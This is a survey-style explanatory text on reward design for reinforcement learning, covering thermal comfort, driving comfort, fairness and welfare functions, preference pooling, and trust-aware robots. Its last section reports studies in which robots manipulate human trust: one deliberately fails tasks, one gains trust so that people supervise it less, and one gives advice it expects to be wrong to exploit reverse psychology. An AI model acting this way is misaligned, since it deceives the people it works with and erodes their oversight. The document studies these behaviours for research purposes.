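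Votes also vary from person to person, and Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite an analysis in which individual votes had a standard deviation of about one point, or roughly 3°C. Fanger designed PMV to predict the average vote of a group, so it can't be expected to match every member's vote. But the standards also apply it to rooms with a single occupant, and Tartarini and Schiavon complain that the standards don't specify how large a group has to be.

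If personal differences were the only problem, PMV would predict averages well. Cheung and colleagues checked this by sorting the records by predicted sensation and averaging the votes in each group. The averages roughly followed the line

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

At a PMV of 2 ("warm"), the average vote is only about 1 ("slightly warm"). The index, at least as calculated in buildings, exaggerates discomfort for people in general. Errors in the clothing and activity estimates could explain part of this, since random errors in an input also flatten the line relating votes to PMV.

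Errors in a comfort index and differences between people need different remedies. Rescaling PMV could bring it closer to the average vote, but two people who share an office might still want temperatures 3°C apart. The controller needs feedback from each of them to learn their preferences.

### Learning temperature preferences from occupants

Awalgaonkar and colleagues found in pilot studies that asking people which of two temperatures they prefer doesn't work. The room took about half an hour to settle at a new temperature, and by then an occupant was likely to have forgotten the old one. The researchers instead asked people whether they wanted the room warmer, cooler or the same.

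The researchers interpret each answer as the slope of a utility curve, which shows how satisfied the person would be at each temperature. "Warmer" at 22°C means the curve is rising there, and "cooler" at 26°C means it is falling. Since they assume the curve has a single peak, the best temperature must lie between the two. The program then chooses the next temperature to try based on the expected improvement over the best one so far. The researchers tested the method on three synthetic occupants and six real ones, and report that it needed between 5 and 11 answers to find a preferred temperature. However, the method considers only air temperature, and preferences may shift with the seasons.

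Most other methods need far more data. In *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that a stable personal model needs 60 to 200 votes per person. Cohort models are meant to reduce this number by using data from similar people. They place each new person in a group based on a few early votes or a questionnaire, for example about personality.

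Hirsch and colleagues tested this idea on six months of votes from 20 people in Singapore and on four weeks of new data from 72 office workers. In both datasets, most answers were "no change", which makes accuracy misleading. One participant gave that answer 225 times out of 231. The personal model for this participant was 97% accurate but didn't correctly predict a single request for a change. The researchers therefore also used macro F1, which scores a model on each of the three answers separately and then averages the scores. Guessing at random on an even mix of answers gives 0.33. The table shows the median scores:

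| Method | Accuracy, Singapore | Macro F1, Singapore | Macro F1, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal model | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Cohort model using early votes | 0.69 | 0.31 | about 0.3 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| PMV | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The cohort models scored no better than simple guesses. Matias Quintana, who led the original study of these models, is an author of the replication, which makes the negative result more credible. The result doesn't prove that cohorts can never help, because 38 of the 72 people in the new data gave their rarest answer fewer than five times and the researchers didn't tune the models. Having so few of these answers is a serious problem for learning a reward, because requests for a change show when a controller should act.

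One way to get more of them is to vary the temperature on purpose. Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* with 58 people, who each spent a working day in a test room in Singapore. The researchers changed the temperature (between 24°C and 28°C) and air speed every half hour, and collected 1,563 votes. They then tested active learning, in which a program selects the votes to request. It trains several models on different parts of the data and requests a vote where their predictions differ most. With 69% of the votes, this method matched a model trained on all of them.

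The controller was tested in a simulated building with no real occupants, using votes recorded from 58 real people. At each step, the program drew on the votes of six participants from similar conditions and applied the chosen temperature to a computer model of the room. The study's reported satisfaction level of 98.3% is the calculated share of simulated occupants likely to be comfortable.

Personal models haven't replaced PMV in most reinforcement learning for buildings. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies from 2020 to 2025 still optimised PMV, votes on thermal sensation or simplified rewards. The paper's controller uses a separate comfort model for each person, trained on real people's votes, weather data and readings from wearable sensors, such as heart rate and skin temperature. Each model estimates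 the probability that the person wants it cooler, warmer or the same. The controller's reward increases with predicted comfort and decreases with unnecessary or unstable changes.

The votes came from real people here too, but their responses to the controller were simulated. The data contained no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so the controller's actions were only proxies for real temperature changes. The models that supplied the reward also predicted the comfort, so if a model wrongly predicted that someone would be comfortable in a cold room, the controller would score well by making the room cold.

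### Comfort terms in driving rewards

Driving research has no equivalent of PMV. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) finds no established standard for a comfort term and lists nine papers whose rewards leave comfort out. Of the papers that include it, six penalise strong acceleration or deceleration, three penalise jerk, and four penalise sharp steering or countersteering. Some penalise more than one of these.

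ISO 2631, an international standard for the vibration that reaches a person's body, is the closest thing to an official measure of comfort. It weights vibrations by frequency, because people tolerate some frequencies better than others. Abouelazm and colleagues consider it impractical for a driving reward because its measure of comfort depends on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height, while a vehicle may change passengers often or drive empty. Passengers also differ in how much jerk they mind, and most rewards ignore these differences. The advantage of jerk is that a vehicle can calculate it from its own motion.

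Penalising hard braking can conflict with safety, as Abouelazm and colleagues warn about two of the papers. The conflict can be large, as a newer reward shows. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained separate agents for fast and comfortable driving in a traffic simulator. The comfort reward subtracts the square of the jerk at every one-second step, while the fast reward has no jerk term. The car can slow down by up to 3 m/s per step. Braking fully for one step loses 18 points, 9 when the braking starts and 9 when it ends. Slowing by 1 m/s in each of three steps removes the same speed but loses only 2 points.

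This reward encourages early, gentle braking, which passengers would presumably like. But if a car ahead stops suddenly, there may be no time to brake gently. The penalty for being one second from a collision is only about 1.4 points per step, much less than the penalty for braking hard. The reward therefore needs a separate, large penalty for the collision itself to make the agent brake hard. Braoui and colleagues chose the main penalties by trial and error and report that the trained agents drove safely in the simulator, so the collision penalty was apparently large enough there.

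Other designs let the passenger decide how much comfort matters. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single agent that accepts different weights for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness while driving. Its comfort term penalises jerk and changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration. Because jerk and changes in acceleration overlap, the term counts forward jolts twice, a kind of redundancy that Knox and colleagues looked for in their audit. In simulated towns, a higher comfort weight led to less jerk and lower speeds. This shows that the agent followed the formula, but it doesn't show whether passengers would find the ride more comfortable.

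### Discomfort that builds up during a ride

Penalties on acceleration and jerk score each moment separately, but motion sickness also depends on what came before. Suppose a winding road adds 0.3 points of sickness a minute, and recovery removes 5% of the current level each minute. After five minutes the level is about 1.4, and after half an hour it is about 4.7, although the driving hasn't changed. A reward that depends only on the current acceleration gives both moments the same score. For the scores to differ, the agent's state has to include how sick the passenger already is.

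Motion sickness would remain a problem even with a better index of momentary comfort or a personal weight on acceleration. Researchers can use single votes from many people to detect that an index is wrong on average, and repeated votes from the same people to see how they differ. But to measure motion sickness, they have to follow passengers through a whole ride.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, added a model of accumulating motion sickness to a simulated car's planner. The model predicts sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The planner weighs predicted sickness against speed and acceleration, and learns the weights from comparisons between rides, using the same choice formula as other preference-learning methods. The weight on collision risk stays fixed, and a separate safety program can override the planner.

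All the passengers were simulated. Alice's emotion score depended only on speed. Bob's depended on speed too, but fell with acceleration and sickness. Zoey's rose with speed until her sickness reached 1, then dropped to −1,000 or lower. Mo and colleagues tested each passenger with low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness, making nine cases, and the car learned from 256 rides in each. In seven cases the average emotion score was higher with the learned weights than with equal weights, but each average covers only four test rides.

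The learned weights poorly reflected what the passengers cared about. For a highly susceptible Zoey, the planner gave acceleration a weight of 0.33 and sickness only 0.06, although acceleration affected her score only by making her sick. For Bob, the weight on sickness was 0.81 when his susceptibility was low and 0.03 when it was high, although his emotion formula was the same in both cases. Mo and colleagues attribute this partly to correlated features. Acceleration contributes to sickness, so different weights can fit the same preferences.

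Suppose that on every recorded ride, sickness is exactly twice acceleration. A passenger who gives acceleration a weight of 1 and sickness a weight of 2 has a total discomfort of 5 times the acceleration, and so does a passenger who gives them weights of 5 and 0. The two would rank all the recorded rides identically. They would disagree, however, about a new pair of rides: a brisk one with acceleration 2 and sickness 4, and a long, gentle one with acceleration 1 and sickness 6. The brisk ride has a discomfort of 10 for both passengers, while the gentle one has a discomfort of 13 for the first and 5 for the second, so the first passenger would choose the brisk ride and the second the gentle one.

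More features did not necessarily help in the simulation either. The planner with all three features had the highest average emotion score in only one of the nine cases. The version without acceleration scored highest in four cases, and so did the version without sickness.

Zoey's case also shows the limits of a weighted sum. At high susceptibility, one of her four test rides took her past the threshold for almost eight seconds, and her average score across the four fell from 0.7 to −33. A weight on sickness penalizes it but doesn't forbid any level, so the planner can still allow more sickness in exchange for speed. Mo and colleagues note that their method doesn't impose Zoey's threshold as a constraint. It also assumes that each passenger's susceptibility is known and that the car can measure emotions during the ride. They leave tests with human passengers to future work.

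## Why fairness is hard to write as a reward

Fairness depends on how outcomes are distributed across people. A reward term can score comfort from one passenger's ride, but no measurement of a single passenger can show whether a shuttle service is fair.

Suppose the shuttle serves two neighbourhoods, East and West. Each morning it can run an express to East, an express to West, or a slow loop through both. An express is worth 10 points to the neighbourhood it serves and nothing to the other, while the loop is worth 4 points to each. If the reward is the total points, an express scores 10 and the loop scores 8, so the agent runs an express, and if East is slightly easier to reach, it runs the East express every morning.

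A designer might try to fix this by giving West more weight. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical delivery company that tries a similar fix. Its agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some places. When the engineers raise the reward for those places, the agent starts to neglect others. The same would happen with the shuttle. If the weights for East and West sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the expresses scores at least 5. The loop scores 4 whatever the weights are, so no fixed weights can make it the best option.

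### Welfare functions

A welfare function is a formula that combines several people's outcomes into one number. Four appear below, with their scores for the East express (10 points for East, 0 for West), the loop (4 points each) and a better route (9 for East, 3 for West).

| Welfare function | Formula | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | 10 | 8 | 12 |
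| Worst-off rule | the lowest of u₁, …, uₙ | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Nash welfare | (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Generalized Gini | w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + wₙ × highest | 3.33 | 4 | 5 |

The Gini weights decrease from w₁ to wₙ and sum to 1. The table uses 2/3 for the worse-off neighbourhood and 1/3 for the better-off one. The loop can beat both expresses because each weight is tied to a rank rather than to a particular neighbourhood. As the weights become nearly equal, the function approaches the average outcome, which ranks options as the sum does. It approaches the worst-off rule when nearly all the weight is on the lowest outcome.

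In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) require a measure of welfare to have three properties. Efficiency means that welfare rises if one person gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that swapping two people's outcomes leaves welfare unchanged. Equity means that welfare rises when a better-off person gives some benefit to a worse-off one, provided the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.

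The sum is efficient and impartial but is unaffected by transfers. The worst-off rule is impartial, but Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it lacks the other two properties. If three people have 0, 4 and 9 points, its value doesn't change when the third person gains points or transfers some to the second. Breaking ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes solves this problem. But the amended rule ranks giving everyone 1 point above giving one person nothing and everyone else 100, which Weng considers debatable. The Gini function has all three properties, and so does Nash welfare if every outcome is positive.

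Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two by also requiring that a welfare function compare two policies using only the ratio between each person's outcomes under them. They prove that, given efficiency, impartiality and a continuity condition, only Nash welfare (or a function that ranks policies identically) meets this requirement. Their proof assumes at least four actions in every state.

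In practice, Nash welfare lets people report their benefits in different units. Suppose East's residents use a scale that doubles their numbers, so the East express becomes (20, 0) and the loop (8, 4). The Gini score rises to 6.67 for the express but only to 5.33 for the loop, so the express now ranks first, although neither service has changed. Nash welfare still ranks the loop first, with 5.7 for the loop and 0 for the express.

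Nash welfare is sensitive to the zero point instead. If each neighbourhood's score includes an extra 10 points that it gets on either route, the express becomes (20, 10) and the loop (14, 14). Nash welfare then ranks the express slightly higher, by 14.1 to 14, while the Gini ranking stays the same. A designer who uses the Gini function therefore needs a common unit of benefit, and one who uses Nash welfare needs a clear definition of zero benefit. Defining zero is awkward for driving rewards, which often include penalties and can be negative.

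A fairer rule need not make average performance much worse. Weng trained one traffic-light controller to minimise average waiting time at a simulated junction with eight lanes, and another to optimise a Gini function of the waiting times in each lane. The second controller distributed the waiting much more evenly, and the average wait was only 1.5% longer. This was a preliminary test at a single junction, so the increase could be larger elsewhere.

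### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose the shuttle flips a coin each morning to decide which neighbourhood gets the express. The result is (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with probability one half. There are two ways to score this policy with the Gini weights above:

- Welfare of expectations: each neighbourhood expects 5 points, so the score is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 5 = 5.
- Expected welfare: each possible result scores 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 3.33, so the average score is also 3.33.

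The loop always gives (4, 4), so it scores 4 under both methods. The coin flip is therefore better than the loop under the first method and worse under the second.

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if every run of it is unfair. Siddique and colleagues instead judge expected outcomes and treat randomisation as a legitimate way to make a policy fairer. People do accept lotteries for things they can't divide, such as the last seat on a bus. Judging expected outcomes also makes computation easier, since an efficient method exists for the Nash welfare of expected outcomes. For expected Nash welfare, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can, in general, get arbitrarily close to the best value (under standard assumptions about computational difficulty), even if actions have no random effects.

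The answer also depends on how long a period counts as one outcome. Over 100 mornings, the coin flip gives each neighbourhood about 500 points, though luck will usually leave one with more than the other. If the designer applies the Gini function to the 100-day totals, the coin flip has an expected welfare of about 487, compared with 400 for the loop. The designer who preferred the loop when judging single mornings would then prefer the coin flip. Alternating the two expresses is even better, since it gives each neighbourhood exactly 500.

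### Fairness over time

Alternating is easy to describe in words, but if the shuttle's state is the same every morning, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express it. Suppose such a reward gives e points for the East express and w for the West express. For East followed by West to beat East twice, w must be larger than e. For West followed by East to beat West twice, e must be larger than w. These can't both be true, and discounting doesn't help because it shrinks the second morning's reward equally in each comparison.

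Researchers call this kind of reward a Markov reward. It can reward alternation only if the state records which neighbourhood got the last express. More complicated ideas of fairness need a longer record. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household and has to remember who got their favourite in previous weeks.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a Gini function and one remaining point to give to either of two people. The point should go to whoever has fewer so far, which is the second person if the totals are 10 and 2 and the first if they are 2 and 10. To solve this, the paper adds each person's running total to the state and rewards each step by the increase in welfare it causes. These increases add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare,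 so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise them. The designer still has to decide when the totals begin, because a count that starts today ignores any years of poor service West has already had.

The paper uses this reward to train a separate program that estimates how much each action would add to welfare. The program then adjusts the action probabilities of an agent that has already learned to maximise the sum, without retraining the agent. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, this method produced the most balanced populations of all those tested. It helped much less in a simulated harvest of four crops. One agent's total harvest rose from 700 to 804, but its harvest of the scarcest crop stayed near zero, at 0.03. Training the same kind of agent on the Gini function from the start raised the harvest of the scarcest crop to 52, but the total was lower,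 at 483.

The paper's proof also doesn't match its stated goal. Siddique and colleagues say they optimise the welfare of expected outcomes, but the rewards in their proof add up to expected welfare. The two can favour different policies, as the coin flip shows.

### Asking people what is fair

The designers of these methods picked the welfare function without asking the people affected. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, start from the idea that people often can't define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. Their method shows a person two individuals, A and B, whom an algorithm has to make a decision about, such as two loan applicants. The person can answer that A should be treated at least as well as B, that B should be treated at least as well as A, that both should be treated the same, or that there is no constraint.

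The algorithm then looks for the most accurate decision rule that mostly fits these answers. Two settings control how strict it is. The first is a tolerance for each pair. Suppose a person says B should do at least as well as A, but A gets a favourable decision 80% of the time and B 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 10 points, the excess violation is 20 points. The second setting limits the average excess violation over all the pairs, with more weight on constraints that more people asked for.

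Jung and colleagues collected fairness judgements from 43 participants, using records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Participants differed widely in what they considered fair and in how much their answers conflicted with accurate prediction. A small share of the constraints derived from those answers caused most of the conflict.

The answers are only relative, so a rule that refused everyone a loan would satisfy all of them. Jung and colleagues intend this, because they use the accuracy goal to determine who should get a favourable outcome. The method also constrains single decisions about individuals, so to use it for a shuttle, a researcher would have to ask people to compare whole patterns of service, such as a month of alternating expresses and a month of loops.

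Preference-based methods usually learn what each person wants for themselves. FPbRL, an earlier method, learns a separate reward for each person and combines these rewards with a Gini function, so its designers still decide how to trade one person's interests against another's. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also learns one reward per person, whom it calls a teacher, but doesn't choose a compromise. It trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers' rewards, and each teacher can pick the policy that suits them best.

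In four simulated control tasks with two conflicting teachers, LEMUR came closest to matching an agent given the true rewards. FPbRL did worse, and an agent trained on the pooled preferences made almost no progress. However, the evaluation credited each teacher with the return of whichever policy in the set served them best. That suits a product with a separate copy for each user, but not a shared shuttle, which can follow only one policy at a time. The test doesn't show how well any single policy in the set would serve both teachers.

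The teachers in these tests were programs. Adikari and colleagues also ran a small trial with human feedback, acting as the teachers themselves. One teacher preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and each compared 200 pairs of video clips. They present the trial as a demonstration of feasibility and leave a study with independent participants to future work.

### What happens when feedback is pooled

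Fairness also matters among the people who give the feedback. Suppose a fast ride is worth 1 point more than a smooth one to 60 of 100 riders, and 5 points less to the other 40. On average, a fast ride is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points relative to a smooth one, so the smooth ride has the higher total benefit. But if every rider answers a comparison according to their own preference, 60% of the answers favour the fast ride. A single reward fitted to these answers with the Bradley-Terry model scores the fast ride higher, because the answers show which ride each person prefers but not how strong the preference is.

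Inconsistent answers can reveal some of that strength. If riders follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the first group chooses the fast ride only 73% of the time, while the second group almost never does. The fast ride then gets 44% of all answers and loses, but with β = 2 it gets 53% and wins. So the pooled result can depend on how carefully people answer, even when their preferences stay the same.

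Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as the rider's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average probability of winning a comparison against the other options.

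One consequence is that an unpopular option can change the winner. Suppose the study adds a smooth ride with a pointless detour. The 60 riders rank the rides fast, smooth, detour, and the other 40 rank them smooth, detour, fast. The probabilities of winning a comparison are:

| Ride | Against fast | Against smooth | Against detour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Smooth | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
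| Detour | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The smooth ride now comes first, although the detour is nobody's favourite and 60% of riders still prefer the fast ride. Those riders could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer the detour to the smooth ride. The smooth ride's average would drop to 40%, and the fast ride would win again with 60%. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

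Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling does rank options by their average value when individual deviations from the average are independent, follow the same distribution for every option and meet a further mild condition. Random slips in judgement may meet these conditions, but the 40 riders' deviations don't, because their strong dislike applies specifically to fast rides. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

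Numerical ratings can recover the average utility, since a least-squares fit to people's true utilities converges to it. But this requires everyone to use the same scale, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their own example supports the opposite worry, that strong preferences will get too little weight. In it, a chatbot advises students on university applications, and most of its users are from high-income families. These users mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which badly hurts the students who need it.

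The researchers propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A fast ride that some riders like and others hate would have a wide distribution, and a cautious system could judge it by the low end. They tested the idea on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The better of their two cautious models did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower. The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles groups of people with different values.

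### One reward or several

Another option is to give each group its own reward. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred short chatbot answers, another preferred long ones, and the third preferred technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons. The researchers tested a single reward model against a method that sorts the data into three clusters and trains a separate reward model on each.

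The single model agreed with the raters 46.9% of the time, and the separate models 67.9%. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets majority preferences dominate. Their data don't support that explanation well, because the three groups were the same size. The group they label the majority had the highest agreement of the three under the single model, at 56.2%, and the lowest under the separate models, at 63.5%.

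The single model was also slightly worse than guessing, which makes it a weak baseline. The researchers tested the models on a quarter of the raters, or about 80 comparisons per group, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of around 5 percentage points. The overall improvement is too large to be chance, but the reduction in the gap could be. No real people took part, and the researchers tested only how well the models predicted preferences, without training a chatbot on them.

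A single reward has some advantages over separate rewards for each group. It is fitted to everyone's answers, so random errors tend to cancel out, while a small group may provide too little data for a reliable reward of its own. Splitting the data also requires somebody to decide how many groups there are and who belongs to each. In the simulation, the clusters only partly matched the true groups, even though the groups had simple and distinct tastes. Real raters' disagreements may not divide them into groups at all. And when people have to share one shuttle, the operator still needs a welfare function to combine their interests. Separate rewards postpone that choice and make it visible.

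The welfare functions above also need information that comparisons don't provide. Adding 10 points to every ride leaves a rider's choices unchanged, so comparisons don't reveal the zero point that Nash welfare needs. They don't provide a common unit for the Gini function either, because they can't separate the strength of a rider's preferences from β. The operator could set each rider's worst ride to 0 and best ride to 1, but this would treat the gap between them as equally important for everyone, including a rider who hardly notices the difference and one who gets sick on fast rides.

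## Experiments with machines that plan around human trust

More comfort is generally better, but more trust isn't. A safety operator who trusts an unreliable shuttle may not stop it in time, while one who distrusts a reliable shuttle will keep braking unnecessarily. The shuttle's behaviour also changes how much people trust it. If its reward includes trust, it has an incentive to increase that trust, which it may be able to do without driving any better.

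### How researchers measure trust

Robotics researchers often use Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Questionnaires measure this attitude directly. A common one, by Muir, asks people how predictable and dependable a robot is, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. Other studies record behaviour, such as whether people intervene or follow advice. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that the literature often treats reliance on a machine's recommendations as trust. Questionnaire and behavioural measures can differ, because a busy operator may leave a machine alone without trusting it.

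Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) contrasts it with undertrust, which leads people to underuse capable systems, and overtrust, which leads them to rely on systems that may fail. In terms of behaviour, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) says people should follow an AI system's advice when it is correct and override it when it is wrong.

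*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from the older literature on automation, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. If a passenger trusts a reliable shuttle because of its friendly voice, her trust fails this condition, since she would also trust an unreliable shuttle with the same voice. Researchers typically test the condition by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring whether people's reliance changes.

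### A robot that estimates trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that takes trust into account when it plans. The robot and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take the object themselves. The team's rewards are:

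| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can't observe trust, so the researchers' model, the trust-POMDP, treats it as a hidden variable with seven levels. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent keeps a probability for each possible value of what it can't see. After each object, the robot updates these probabilities using two models fitted to human data.

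One model describes how trust changes. It usually rises when the robot succeeds, falls when it fails, and stays the same or drops slightly when the person intervenes. The other describes how trust affects behaviour. Trust determines b, the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed with an object. The person then lets the robot continue with probability

P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure]))

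This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between letting the robot continue and taking the object, where taking the object is worth 0.

Suppose b is 0.6 for every object when trust is low and 0.9 when trust is high. The person then lets the robot take the glass 14% of the time at low trust and 86% at high trust. For a bottle, the figures are 65% and 71%, because dropping one carries no penalty. Whether the person intervenes is therefore better evidence of trust when the object is risky. If the robot starts out considering low and high trust equally likely, the probability it assigns to high trust rises to 67% when the person lets it take the can, but only to 52% when the person lets it take a bottle.

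The planner chooses actions for their effect on trust as well as their immediate reward. If a robot always succeeds but the person starts with little trust in it, reaching for the glass straight away earns about 0.4 points on average. If moving the bottles first raises b to 0.9, reaching for the glass then earns an average of 2.6 points. The reward contains no term for trust, so the robot builds trust only because it leads to fewer interventions.

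Chen and colleagues fitted the models to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and answered Muir's questionnaire after each object. Including trust only slightly improved the predictions of participants' interventions.

### Results of the table-clearing experiments

The researchers compared this robot with one that ignored trust, first with 201 people online and then with 20 people and a real robot arm. Both robots always succeeded. The robot that ignored trust began with the glass, which had the highest reward, while the trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

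The trust-POMDP teams earned significantly more reward in both experiments. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real arm, nobody intervened on the can and people intervened 71% less often on the glass, though each group had only 10 people. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, partly because an early success with the glass or can raised trust a lot. The trust-POMDP robot did better because people already trusted it by the time it reached for the risky objects, and a reward for average trust would not have captured this.

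Chen and colleagues studied overtrust only in simulation, using the models they had fitted. They assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, so the team would lose 7.8 points on average if the person let it continue. They also let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The best policy started by reaching for the can. If the simulated person allowed this, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to step in at the glass. If the person took the can, the robot inferred that trust was already low and went for the glass without failing on purpose.

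Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points of reward, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

This policy reduced trust over time but scored higher on average than one that maximised trust (−1.36 points against −1.65). Later papers on trust-aware robots attribute findings about this conflict between trust and performance to Chen and colleagues' experiments with people, but the comparison comes from the simulation. Lower trust was appropriate for the glass but not for the bottles, which the robot could move well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for trust can't represent such differences. A robot that could speak might warn the person about the glass, but their robot arm had no way to speak.

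Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, tested a robot that builds trust so that people will supervise it less. They recruited 79 people, nearly all students, to supervise a simulated robot for 10 rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. Their map differed from the robot's, so its most efficient route often looked wrong to them. The trust-aware robot took the route they expected while trust was low and the most efficient route once trust was high. Its trust score in the last round averaged 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took the most efficient route. A robot that always took the expected route gained trust faster but used more resources on travel and supervision combined.

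The researchers assumed that the robot's map is right, and the strategy is safe only if it is. They note that a robot unsure of its own model should include a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, so that it doesn't build complete trust without deserving it.

### When a robot gains from distrust

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) showed in simulation that a robot can also benefit from being distrusted. The robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear at each one. The reward penalises injury and lost time. The penalty for wearing the gear is 61 points if there is a threat and 50 if there isn't, while the penalties for going without it are 110 and 6. The gear is therefore worth wearing if the probability of a threat is above 47%.

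In the reverse-psychology model, a person with trust t follows the robot's advice with probability t and otherwise does the opposite. To get someone with a trust of 0.8 to leave the gear off, the robot recommends leaving it off and succeeds 80% of the time. With someone whose trust is 0.2, it can succeed just as often by recommending the gear. A trust of 0.5 is worst for the robot, because the person is then equally likely to leave the gear off whatever the robot recommends.

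In the simulation, trust equals α/(α + β). Advice that turns out right adds 10 to α, and advice that turns out wrong adds 20 to β, so the quickest way to move trust out of the middle of its range is to lower it. If α and β both start at 100, right advice raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52, and wrong advice lowers it to 0.45. Under the task reward alone, the best policy near the middle leaned towards giving advice that the robot expected to be wrong.

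This behaviour disappeared when the planner used a different model of the person. In the disuse model, people who don't follow the robot rely on their own, less accurate information about the site. Bad advice doesn't help them, so the robot does best when they trust it. But when Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's information as more accurate than the robot's, low trust became more valuable again, because the robot then does better if the person ignores it.

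To discourage manipulation, the researchers added a bonus for each action that increased trust. The bonus starts at about 30 points at the first site and shrinks almost to zero by the last. The table shows average results for an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33:

| Reward | Planner's model of the person | Person's actual behaviour | Task score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 |
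| Task only | Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task only | Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 |
| Task plus trust | Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −833 | 0.35 |
| Task plus trust | Reverse psychology | Disuse | −763 | 0.35 |
| Task plus trust | Disuse | Disuse | −713 | 0.48 |

With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, although it still manipulated distrustful people at the last site, where the bonus was negligible. The bonus lowers the score by 65 points if people do the opposite of what they are told, but raises it by 46 points if they merely ignore the robot, because it makes the robot rely less on a wrong model of them. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people use reverse psychology on one another, but didn't test whether people respond to robots this way.

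### Limiting the cost of a trust reward

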